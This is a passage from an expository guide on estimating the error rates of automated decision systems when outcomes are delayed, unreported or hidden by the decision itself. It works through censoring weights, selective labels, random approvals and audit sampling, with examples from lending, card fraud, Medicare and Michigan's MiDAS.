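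A few early failures can reveal very little about how many will follow. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022) describes a fleet of rocket motors in which 1,937 had worked when used and three had failed catastrophically. Engineers feared that the motors were wearing out in storage and wanted to know what fraction would fail by the age of 20 years. The data gave a confidence interval from 2.3% to 99.99%. The problem was harder because nobody knew exactly when the three motors had become defective.

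According to the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou, follow-up is *sufficient* only if the longest observation lasts at least as long as the longest possible delay. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) explains that when follow-up is shorter, nobody can tell late cases from those that will never have the event, and the estimated share of harmless cases will often be too high.

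With many standard delay curves, including the exponential, a harm can in theory surface at any age, so no finite period meets the condition. Analysts can instead choose a tolerable share *ε* of harms that have yet to surface. For delays that follow a Weibull curve, with scale *b* and shape *a*, Silva-Resende and colleagues give the minimum follow-up as

*b* × (−log *ε*)^(1/*a*)

An exponential delay has *a* = 1 and *b* equal to its mean. With a tolerance of 5%, the first system in the table needs 12 months and the second needs 28. But the formula requires the delay curve, which three months of data could not establish. An operator can use the formula safely only with delays from older, complete cohorts.

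*Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that a long flat stretch in a Kaplan-Meier curve is ambiguous evidence that all the harms have surfaced, and can lead analysts to overestimate the cured share. Formal tests are not fully reliable either. The same paper reports a criticism that the result of Maller and Zhou's 1994 test does not move consistently in one direction as follow-up gets longer. In simulations for *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), Maller and Zhou's 1996 test gave false rejections more often than its stated rate.

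Different kinds of case may also need different lengths of follow-up. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, by Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), presents a test that allows for this. They found that requiring every category to pass its own test is so strict that it often fails to recognise follow-up that is long enough.

A cure model estimates the share of harmful cases from the fitted curve, but even with plenty of data it does not identify which cases those are. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) fitted such a model to hard drives and estimated that 3.3% were prone to early failure, but could not identify any of those drives. The model fitted the existing data slightly better than an alternative with two competing patterns of failure, but predicted held-out data less well.

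An operator can avoid much of this difficulty if it only needs to know how many harms surface within a fixed period, such as 12 months. Following a cohort for those 12 months gives that number, even if more harms appear later.

### Recall, precision and calibration with unfinished cases

Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimate how often harm occurs. To judge a model's scores or flags, the operator must also compare each prediction with its outcome, but some outcomes are still unknown. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* adjust for this by weighting the cases with known outcomes so that they also represent the cases without them.

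Let *G*(*t*) be the chance that follow-up lasts until age *t*. A case whose outcome became known at age *t* gets the weight

*w* = 1/*G*(*t*)

*t* is the case's age when the harm or competing exit happened, or the horizon if the case reached it without either. Unfinished cases get a weight of zero. If only half of all decisions were made at least 12 months ago, each one that reaches 12 months without harm counts twice. When follow-up ends only because of the snapshot date, the operator can calculate *G* from the decision dates. If customers also drop out, the analyst can estimate *G* with the Kaplan-Meier method, treating the end of follow-up as the event.

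With *y* = 1 for harm within the horizon and 0 otherwise, and *f* = 1 for a flagged case and 0 otherwise, the measures become:

- precision = sum of *w* × *f* × *y* / sum of *w* × *f*
- recall = sum of *w* × *f* × *y* / sum of *w* × *y*
- Brier score = sum of *w* × (predicted risk − *y*)² / number of cases

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. *Calibration* means predicted risks match actual rates. Among loans with a predicted risk of about 5%, the weighted share that default (the sum of *w* × *y* divided by the sum of *w*) should be near 5%.

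Suppose a lender approved 500 loans 12 months ago and another 500 six months ago. Each group had 20 defaults in its first six months, and the older group had ten more after that. The model had flagged 50 loans in each group as risky, but the lender approved them anyway. The flagged loans included 12 of the 20 early defaults in each group and two of the ten late ones. Early defaults count once, while late defaults and loans that reached 12 months without defaulting count twice, because only the older group has been observed beyond six months.

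| Measure | Unfinished cases counted as harmless | Finished cases only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 5.0% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Precision | 26% | 42% | 28% |
| Recall | 52% | 52% | 47% |

Recall is too high without the weights because the model catches early defaults better than late ones.

The weights depend on *uninformative censoring*, which means that cases whose follow-up ends have the same remaining risk as similar cases of the same age that the operator is still following. When the snapshot ends the follow-up, newer decisions must be as risky as older ones. An operator who uses the weights to look for a recent deterioration is assuming that there has not been one. Calculating the weights separately for each model version avoids mixing versions, but a new version may have no old decisions.

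*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) identifies a related fault in the weighted Brier score, which can be biased when follow-up ends on a known date and the case features reveal how long each case could have been followed. A model version number would reveal this, since every decision by the newest version is recent. The paper proposes scoring only the cases that could have been followed for the full period in question. For the lender's 12-month score, that means using only the older 500 loans, so the result describes decisions made a year ago.

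The weights fail when no decision has reached the 12-month horizon, because the chance of being followed that long is zero and the weight would be one divided by zero. If 1% of decisions have reached the horizon, the weights can be calculated, but each of those decisions that caused no harm counts as 100 cases, so a single unusual one can change the result.

A new version that has run for three months can have a three-month recall but no 12-month recall. Without data from older cohorts, its 12-month error rate is just as uncertain. Yin and colleagues note that any continuation of a young cohort's curve fits its data equally well. With the earlier hazards of 1% and 5%, about 2.7% of decisions would have caused harm by three months and 13.7% would have exited. The data alone are consistent with any 12-month error rate from 2.7% to 86.3%, and a narrower range requires an assumption about the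 remaining nine months.

### When the worst cases stay open longest

Uninformative censoring is a poor assumption when bad decisions take longer to resolve. For example, a company might use an algorithm to set the price at which it buys homes to resell. A purchase is harmful if the company later sells the home at a loss. Homes bought at a sensible price sell quickly, while those it overpaid for stay on the market.

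Suppose it bought 1,000 homes in one month, and six months later it has sold 700, including 70 at a loss.

| Months until sale | Homes sold | Sold at a loss | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| 3–4 | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 5–6 | 150 | 33 | 22% |

An analyst who assumes that the 300 unsold homes are like the 700 sold ones will report an error rate of 10%. But homes that take longer to sell are more likely to sell at a loss. If the unsold homes sell at a loss only as often as the latest sales did, the final error rate will be 13.6%. If 40% of them sell at a loss, it will be 19%. It could be anywhere from 7%, if none of them sell at a loss, to 37%, if all of them do.

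Gaikwad (2026) describes a general version of this problem in *Delay Complexity Dimension*. When the delay depends on the outcome, the cases labeled within a fixed window can be a biased sample, and treating the missing labels as uninformative can mislead a model. The delay can also be useful evidence. Here, a home that has been for sale for six months is a worse prospect than one listed last week.

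The company can use that evidence if it has records of older purchases. It would treat a sale at a loss as the harm and a sale without a loss as a competing exit, then use the Aalen-Johansen estimator to estimate how often homes still unsold at six months eventually sold at a loss. This works while the housing market stays much the same. If prices have fallen since the older homes sold, the method will underestimate how many of the remaining homes will sell at a loss. Asking prices that the company has already cut below what it paid would be an earlier sign.

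The method also fails if the company rents out the homes it cannot sell. Treating those homes as censored assumes that they would have sold as well as the others still on the market. Treating renting as a competing exit is worse, because it counts some of the algorithm's most expensive mistakes as harmless. The company would need to value each home when it stops trying to sell it, and record a harm if the value is below the purchase price.

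## Harms that go unreported and decisions whose outcome is never seen

The corrections described so far work only when a harm eventually reaches the operator's data. Waiting longer does not reveal frauds that nobody reports, or whether refused applicants would have repaid. A larger cohort makes the estimated rate more precise but does not remove the bias caused by these missing outcomes.

### What happens to 10,000 frauds

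*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) describes an invented card network that handles a million payments a month. Of these, 10,000 are fraudulent, and most of those frauds never become usable labels.

| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| The network declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report has not arrived yet | 1,500 | 2,500 |
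| The label is wrong | About 200 | About 2,300 |

Waiting can recover at most 1,500 of the 7,700 missing frauds. The network records about 2,300 frauds in 960,000 payments, a rate of 0.24%, when the true rate is 1%. The recorded frauds are also atypical, since most are easy to recognise and come from banks that report diligently.

The 4,000 declined frauds did no harm, so they do not belong in the error rate for approvals. If the 960,000 payments are the ones the network approved, 6,000 of them were fraudulent, which is a harm rate of 0.63%, and more than 60% of those frauds are missing from the recorded labels. On the same assumption, the network wrongly declined 36,000 genuine payments out of 40,000 declined, and those mistakes would not appear in the fraud data.

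### Correcting each stage

Dhama, who works at Mastercard, proposes an estimator that corrects for the frauds lost at each stage. For a payment with given features, such as the amount and the type of shop, let *e* be the chance that the network approves it, *r* the chance that a fraud report follows, and *p* the chance that the report arrives in time. Each fraud in the data then counts as 1/(*e* × *r* × *p*) frauds. In the example, 60% of frauds get approved, two-thirds of those lead to a report, and 62.5% of the reports arrive in time. The product is 25%, so each of the 2,500 recorded frauds counts as four, which restores the original 10,000.

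That calculation uses the approval rate for frauds, which a real network would not have. It would have only the approval rate for all payments, 96%, which would give an estimate of 6,250. The method therefore needs features detailed enough to explain why the network approved one payment and declined another.

The full estimator also uses a model's prediction *f* of the fraud risk. In its simplest form, each payment contributes

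*f* + *O* × (*Y* − *f*)/(*e* × *r* × *p*)

where *O* is 1 if the label has arrived and 0 if it has not, and *Y* is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. If the predictions are right, the differences between *Y* and *f* average out to zero. If they are wrong but the three chances are right, the weighted differences correct them. The average is therefore sound as long as one of the two parts is. A longer version applies the same idea to each stage separately, so a network with good data on delays but poor data on reporting needs to rely on predictions only for the reporting stage.

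Wrong labels need another correction. Suppose that, in the labelled data, 10% of genuine payments are labelled as fraud and 5% of frauds are labelled as genuine. Both figures fall within the ranges that Dhama considers typical. If 78% of all the labels are "fraud", the true share of fraud is (0.78 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 80%. The network has to get the two mislabelling rates from another source, such as independent investigations or the results of contested disputes.

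The method also assumes that the recorded features capture everything about fraud risk that affects whether a label appears. This assumption fails if a bank declines payments because of a private alert that the network cannot see, and the estimator then underestimates fraud among declined payments. The method fails completely where a bank blocks every payment to some type of shop, because the chance *e* is then zero and no recorded fraud cases can represent the missing ones.

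The assumption about the reporting stage is the hardest to accept. Dhama assumes that, among approved payments with the same features, a legitimate payment is as likely to be reported as fraud as a fraudulent one. But people file fraud reports mainly because a fraud has happened. To estimate total fraud from the number of reports, the network needs to know what share of frauds people report, and it cannot learn this from records that contain only reported frauds. It would have to ask a random sample of cardholders about their recent payments, just as some manufacturers survey owners who have not made a claim.

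Dhama proves that the estimator has good statistical properties under its assumptions, but a test on real payments is not among the paper's listed contributions. Dhama says the estimator can't be validated directly because nobody has the true labels, and suggests indirect checks instead. For example, the estimated fraud rate should stay about the same whether the network allows 60 or 120 days for reports to arrive. This would test the correction for delay, but a network that overestimates how many frauds people report could still get a stable estimate that is too low.

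Missing reports can also distort comparisons between groups. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which untested patients count as healthy. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men but only 40% of the women, regardless of symptoms. The records show the disease in 8% of men and 4% of women. A model that misses the same share of cases in both groups would appear to harm women half as often as men.

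Chang and Wiens replace the "healthy" label assumed for untested patients with an estimated probability of disease, then repeatedly retrain the model and update the estimates until the estimates settle. This reduced the bias in simulations and in a sepsis task built partly from real hospital records. The method cannot help with patients whom doctors would never test.

### Refused cases

*Selective labels* are outcomes that an operator sees only for some decisions, because the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. A judge who refuses bail, for instance, never finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised the problem in 2017.

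Suppose an AI system receives 10,000 applications. It refuses 2,000 and approves 8,000, of which 160 prove harmful, so the harm rate among approvals is 2%. A *needless refusal*, where the case would have proved harmless, is also a mistake. The *total error rate* is the share of all applications that end in either a harmful approval or a needless refusal. It is 1.6% (160 in 10,000) if every refusal prevented a harm, and 21.6% (2,160 in 10,000) if none did. The outcomes of the approved cases cannot narrow that range without further assumptions, however long the operator waits.

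A system that learns only from the outcomes of cases it approves can also drift. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model accepts only applicants who turn out well. Every observed outcome then supports the model's rule, so retraining pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

#### Reweighting the approvals

The operator can give more weight to approved cases that resemble the refused ones. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants have low credit scores. The system approves 500 of them, and 60 of those approvals (12%) prove harmful. It approves 7,500 of the other 8,000 applicants, and 100 of those approvals (1.3%) prove harmful. If refused applicants are like approved ones with similar scores, about 187 of the 2,000 refused cases would have caused harm, and the other 1,813 refusals would have been needless. Adding the 160 harmful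 approvals gives a total error rate of 19.7%.

This estimate is too high if the system refused people for good reasons that the credit score does not show. Reweighting also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the easiest cases to refuse never appear among the approvals. For example, a defendant arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. If a system approves very few people in some group, the weights become unstable, as they do when few decisions have reached the horizon.

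De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest recording the experts' prediction as the outcome in cases where the experts nearly always agree. This can help train a model, but it cannot be used to measure how often the experts are wrong, because it assumes that the refusals they agree on are right.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had a rare chance to check such methods in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, because the online lender Monedo had approved some applications at random. They used each method to predict what share of loans would go bad if a new model chose the borrowers, then compared the prediction with the outcomes in the random sample.

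| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 3.2 |
| Weights combined with predictions | 11.7 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 1.3 |

Across all of Kozodoi and colleagues' measures, reweighting did no better than ignoring refused applicants. The third method, which belongs to the same family as Dhama's estimator, did worst, although they had to adapt it for credit scoring. *Bayesian evaluation* uses the lender's existing scores to give each refused applicant a probability of default, draws many sets of random outcomes from those probabilities and averages the results. It depends on the scores being roughly right. When they were poor in simulations, it still did better than ignoring refused applicants, but it removed only about half of the error.

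#### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. The same approach works for loan officers if the lender assigns applications to them at random. Suppose a strict officer approves 800 of 1,000 applications and 16 of them lead to harm, while a lenient officer approves 900 of another 1,000 and 36 lead to harm. The 100 extra approvals led to 20 extra harms, so about 80 of the 100 applications that only the lenient officer would approve are harmless.

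The strict officer therefore made at least 80 needless refusals. The outcomes of another 100 cases remain unseen because both officers would refuse them. The strict officer's total error rate is between 9.6% and 19.6%, a range about half as wide as the original. This assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. If the officers look for different things, the 20 additional harms do not all come from 100 additional cases.

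The lender can test a model in a similar way by taking the lenient officer's 900 approvals, removing the 100 that the model rates riskiest and counting the harms among the rest. If 12 remain, the model does better than the strict officer, who had 16 at the same approval rate. An automated system may have no lenient counterpart, but the operator can create one by sending a random share of cases to a version with a looser threshold.

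#### Bounds and recent work on inference

An operator can also state how different the refused cases might be and calculate the range of error rates that follows. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits the difference in *odds*, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If *p* is the harm rate among observed cases and the odds for similar hidden cases differ by at most a factor of Γ, the hidden harm rate lies between

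*p*/(*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p*/(1 − *p* + Γ*p*)

With a harm rate of 2% among accepted cases and a limit of Γ = 2, the refused cases would have a harm rate between 1.0% and 3.9%, and the total error rate would be between 20.8% and 21.4%. This range is only as reliable as the limit. If 35% of the refused cases would cause harm, Γ would have to be at least 26, and the true total error rate would be 14.6%. A system that refuses risky applicants should produce a large difference in the odds of harm between accepted and refused cases, so choosing a small limit means assuming that the system does not work.

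Mansouri's method applies such limits to the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. It also separates sampling error from uncertainty about hidden outcomes. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the sampling error.

Some hidden outcomes can still be recovered. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never occur. A patient who went to another hospital has an outcome that linked records may reveal, but a loan that was never made has none. Mansouri shows how to choose which existing outcomes to recover when each costs money. The best choices have a wide range of plausible values and would change the measured loss most for their cost. In tests that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16%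 when the outcomes were chosen at random.

Bounds can sometimes show which of two algorithms is better even when the error rate stays unknown. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a different algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without treating them less equally. In some cases they can construct an algorithm that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. They also provide statistical tests for the easier case where recorded features fully explain who was selected. In October 2026 they were still developing their software and applications to real data.

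### Approving a random few

The strongest remedy is to approve a small random sample of the cases the system would refuse and observe the outcomes. Suppose the operator approves 100 of the 2,000 refused cases and 65 prove harmless. That suggests about 1,300 of the refusals were needless. Adding the 160 harmful approvals gives 1,460 errors in 10,000 decisions, a total error rate of 14.6%. With only 100 cases sampled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12.7% to 16.5%. Reweighting had put the rate at 19.7% because it underestimated the risk of the refused applicants.

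This works without any assumption about why the system refused each case, because the random draw doesn't depend on the reason. The released cases still need the full horizon to mature, although the earlier corrections for late outcomes apply to them too. Staff must also treat them like other approvals. If a collector calls these borrowers more often because a label marks them as risky, their default rate no longer shows what would have happened after an ordinary approval.

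#### Lenders that have done it

Monedo's random sample contained 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo approved in the normal way. The random sample includes people Monedo would have approved anyway. Kozodoi and colleagues report that it has historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. At those rates, between 73% and 84% of the applicants it normally refuses would have fallen at least three months behind, and roughly a sixth to a quarter of its refusals would have been needless. This estimate is rough because the approval rate in the study's data falls outside that range.

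Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, describe a period in which an Asian lender approved every applicant, for loans averaging about $450. They used the results to estimate how applicants refused by the lender's staff would have repaid, and found that the staff had favoured women. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) also used a period of universal approval to get outcomes for its test data, on a platform that had previously approved 43.68% of applications.

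#### Cost and ethics

The cost of approving applicants at random is fairly easy to estimate. At the normal bad rate, about 770 of Monedo's 1,967 loans would have been bad, but the random sample had about 1,300, or 530 more. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount due on each bad loan. On those figures, the additional bad loans cost about $117,000. They also estimate that a more accurate evaluation method would help the lender choose how many applicants to approve, raising profit by about $29 a loan. If a random sample brought a similar gain, it would pay for itself after about 4,000 loans.

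Random approvals can harm applicants who cannot afford the loan, as well as the lender. Hu and colleagues report that the Asian platform barred defaulters from borrowing again, sent their names to a government credit register and put them on a blacklist shared with other lenders. In card payments, letting a fraudulent payment through can cost money to a cardholder or shop that never agreed to take part.

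An operator can reduce the harm by releasing fewer of the riskiest cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 refusals are borderline and 1,000 are clear. The operator releases 80 borderline cases, of which 64 prove harmless, and 20 clear cases, of which 10 prove harmless. Scaling up each group gives 800 + 500, or the same 1,300 needless refusals. The release causes 26 harms instead of 35, but the margin of error is about a quarter wider. If the operator never releases the clear cases, it avoids another 10 harms but can't estimate how many of those 1,000 refusals were needless.

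Smaller loans, compensation and no penalties for defaulting would also protect people in a random release. But smaller loans are easier to repay, so their results may understate the risk of full-sized ones. Random release would be indefensible for a scan with signs of cancer or a defendant accused of murder, so the operator would have to use bounds, disagreements between deciders or a random review that leaves the decision unchanged.

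### Why successful appeals do not measure wrong refusals

An appeal can show that a refusal was wrong without anyone having to approve the request first to see the outcome, but people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans within the US public health programme for older and disabled people, often require approval before they pay for treatment. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million such requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they appealed. The figures include decisions by staff and software.

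Appeals reversed 9.6% of all denials, and nobody reconsidered the 88.3% that went unchallenged. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to 97.9%, if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate of about 82% covers only the denials that were appealed. It may be too high as an estimate for all denials, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can.

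A reversal is also imperfect evidence that the original decision was wrong. The insurer may have refused correctly on the documents it had, then changed its mind when the doctor sent better ones. Changes in the number of appeals don't reliably show whether decisions have improved or worsened either. If a simpler form doubles the number of appeals, reversals will probably rise even though the decisions are the same, and an insurer that makes appeals harder will reduce its apparent error count.

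Many mistakes can go unnoticed when few people appeal, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its automated system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of claiming benefits fraudulently. The agency sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer used, so some learned of the accusation only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. More than a year later, the state published a review of 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement. The state found that 93% were wrong.

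The review could measure the error rate because it covered every automated finding in the period, including those nobody had challenged. Even a random sample of unchallenged decisions would have revealed an error rate that high within weeks. The next section explains how to draw such a sample.

### When the decision changes the outcome

A hospital warning system can look worse because its warnings help doctors prevent illness. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors prevent 45 of those illnesses, so only 15 of the flagged patients become ill. Another 20 patients whom the system did not flag also become ill.

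| Measure | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 15% |
| Recall | 75% | 43% |

The 45 successful warnings look like false alarms in the hospital's records. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to treat early signs of illness as harmless and stop giving the warnings that led to preventive treatment. Longer follow-up will not correct the figures, because the prevented illnesses will never appear in the records.

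The hospital can avoid the problem before launch by running the system silently, recording its warnings without showing them to anyone. It can then use patients' outcomes to measure how often the warnings are right under existing care. Once the system is in use, the hospital could hide a random share of warnings. If 60% of patients with hidden warnings become ill and 15% of those with visible ones do, the precision is 60%, and showing a warning lowers the risk of illness by 45 percentage points. But in a trial with 100 hidden warnings, 45 people would become ill who could have been protected. Such a trial is defensible only while doctors are seriously unsure whether the warnings help, and it should stop when the answer is clear.

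A less harmful option is to compare patients just above the warning threshold with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only the first gets a warning. This can show whether warnings help borderline patients, but not whether they help patients at the highest risk, whose treatment matters most.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that operators should judge a prediction system as an intervention, by what happens to people when an organisation uses it. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, which found that advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, without anyone having to work out which individual warnings were correct. But such a trial measures the whole process, including how staff respond. In another trial they describe,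 job-centre staff largely ignored software that recommended programmes for unemployed people. The recommendations could still have been good even if a trial like this found no benefit.

Decisions can also make a wrong prediction look right. If a model predicts that a patient in a coma after cardiac arrest will not recover, and doctors withdraw life support, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction. Randomly choosing which patients stay on life support would be unethical. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose outcome is unknown because of the treatment decision, and asks experts to estimate whether the second group would have recovered. A hospital can use these estimates to check predictions that it would otherwise leave out or count as correct.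 But if doctors are generally too pessimistic about some kind of patient, the experts may be too, and their estimates will then fail to reveal the model's error.

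## Reviewing a sample of decisions before outcomes arrive

If Michigan's unemployment agency had reviewed 100 of its automated fraud findings, picked at random in the first month, it would probably have found that between 88 and 98 were wrong. An *audit sample* is a set of decisions that the operator selects by a known random rule, so that people or other software can judge them without waiting for the outcome. This gives the operator an estimate of the error rate within days or weeks, but it takes reviewers' time.

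### What a review measures

A review estimates the rate of wrong decisions, which can differ from the rate of harmful ones. Suppose that in the stolen card case, the delivery address, device and price all looked normal. A reviewer who saw only the file would call the approval sound, although it was harmful. An investigator who phoned the cardholder would discover the fraud weeks before the chargeback. With a loan, no phone call can reveal whether the borrower will stop paying next spring, so a review can test only whether the decision was sound given the information available at the time.

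Medicare's published figures have the same limit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* gives an improper payment rate of 6.55% for traditional, government-run Medicare in fiscal 2025. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that an improper payment is one that did not meet the programme's requirements, and that the rate does not measure fraud. The rate includes underpayments and payments with too little information to tell whether they were proper.

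An audit should also test whether refusals were justified, although only releasing some refused cases at random shows how they would have turned out.

### How many decisions to review

The number of reviews depends on the expected rate *p* and the margin of error *h* that the operator can accept. For a 95% confidence interval it is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²

Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 reviews. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a bank with ten million decisions needs about as many reviews as one with 100,000.

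A margin of error of half a percentage point is a quarter of a 2% error rate but larger than a 0.2% rate, so for rare errors it is easier to plan the sample by the number of errors found. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures videos that break its rules, says that a margin of 20% of the rate requires roughly 100 violations in the sample. That means about 5,000 random reviews at a rate of 2%, and 50,000 at 0.2%.

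The error rate may be above zero even if reviewers find no errors. If the true rate is 1%, reviewers who check 300 random decisions will find no errors about 5% of the time. After *n* random reviews without an error, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 reviews. Meta publishes only an upper limit for violations that its users see very rarely.

### Reviewing risky cases more often

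An operator can review fewer decisions by sampling risky ones more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 2,000 of them wrong, and 1,550 of the wrong ones are among the 10,000 that a risk score rates riskiest.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Decisions each review represents | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
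| Riskiest tenth | 10,000 | 600 | 93 | 16.7 | 1,550 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,600 | 98 | | 2,000 |

The estimated error rate is 2%, with a margin of about half a percentage point, from 1,600 reviews instead of 3,000. Dividing the 98 errors by the 1,600 reviews without the weights would give 6.1%.

Liu shows that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the expected risk. The riskiest tenth of decisions has 31 times the error rate of the rest, so those decisions should be about 5.6 times as likely to enter the sample. Making them 31 times as likely would leave only 360 of the 1,600 reviews for the other 90,000 decisions. The margin of error would then be 0.7 points, no better than if the 1,600 reviews were chosen without the risk score.

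Pinterest has used weighted samples every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a risk score to the sampling rule raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did.

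The score doesn't have to be accurate for the estimate to be right on average. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the simulated score, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate, but the interval became 63% wider. The estimate does require every decision to have some chance of review, however safe it looks. Liu suggests drawing between 10% and 50% of the sample regardless of score, which also protects against offenders who learn to get low scores.

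The estimate is still least reliable for the low-risk group, where each of the five errors in the example represents 90 decisions. If the sample had by chance contained two errors instead of five, the estimate would be 1.7% and the calculated margin would shrink to 0.4 points, even though the operator would have less reason to trust the estimate. Liu found that the stratified Wilson interval, which adjusts for small counts in each group, worked better for YouTube than the usual formula.

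Reviews can also arrive late, and reviewers may take longer to confirm that a decision was wrong than that it was sound, so Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

### Why checking only flagged cases misleads

Many companies already employ reviewers but give them only the cases that the AI flags. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes this arrangement for card payments. Investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and record each payment as fraudulent or genuine. Frauds that the system did not flag are discovered later, when customers dispute the payments, and undisputed payments eventually count as genuine.

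The investigators' findings show how many alerts are correct, but not how many frauds the system missed. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a day with 50 fraudulent cards, 40 of which are among the 100 that investigators check, so the system has caught 80% of the fraudulent cards. If a new kind of theft raised the total to 200 and the model recognised none of the additional cases, investigators would still find 40 fraudulent cards in 100, but the system would have caught only 20%.

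The alerts can look more accurate when fraud increases. In the team's records of European online payments, the share of checked cards that proved fraudulent peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards.

Reweighting cannot correct this kind of sample, because payments ranked too low to be checked can never enter it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a standard reweighting method to train a model on the investigators' findings, and the model performed worse than the same kind of model without weights. The method did work in a test where payments were selected by amount instead of risk. A model trained only on investigators' findings was good at picking the riskiest cards, but it was by far the worst in the comparison at ranking all payments.

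Random checks are the obvious remedy, but the team expects investigators to ignore requests for them, because each one leaves a riskier payment unchecked. Many random checks are also needed when fraud is this rare, at about 0.2% of the payments in the data. At the 100 checks a day that the team assumed, the 50,000 random checks mentioned above would take the investigators 500 days. An operator with this problem needs weighted sampling, a wider margin of error or cheaper reviewers.

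### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flag 2% of sound ones. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the reviewers will flag 80% × 2% + 2% × 98%, or 3.56%, of all decisions. More than half of those flags are mistakes, because sound decisions far outnumber wrong ones.

The *Rogan-Gladen formula*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, reverses the calculation:

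true rate = (observed rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of sound decisions they wrongly flag. In the example, the estimated share of wrong decisions is (3.56% − 2%)/(80% − 2%) = 2%. The earlier correction for mislabelled frauds uses the same formula.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Even if the operator knew *r* and *f* exactly, the margin from 3,000 reviews would grow from 0.5 to 0.85 points, and the operator would need about 8,700 reviews to bring it back to 0.5. In practice *f* is uncertain too, and small errors in it change the estimate a great deal. An operator that believed *f* was 1% would estimate a true rate of 3.2%, while one that believed it was 3% would estimate 0.7%. By comparison, an operator that put *r* at 70% instead of 80% would estimate 2.3%.

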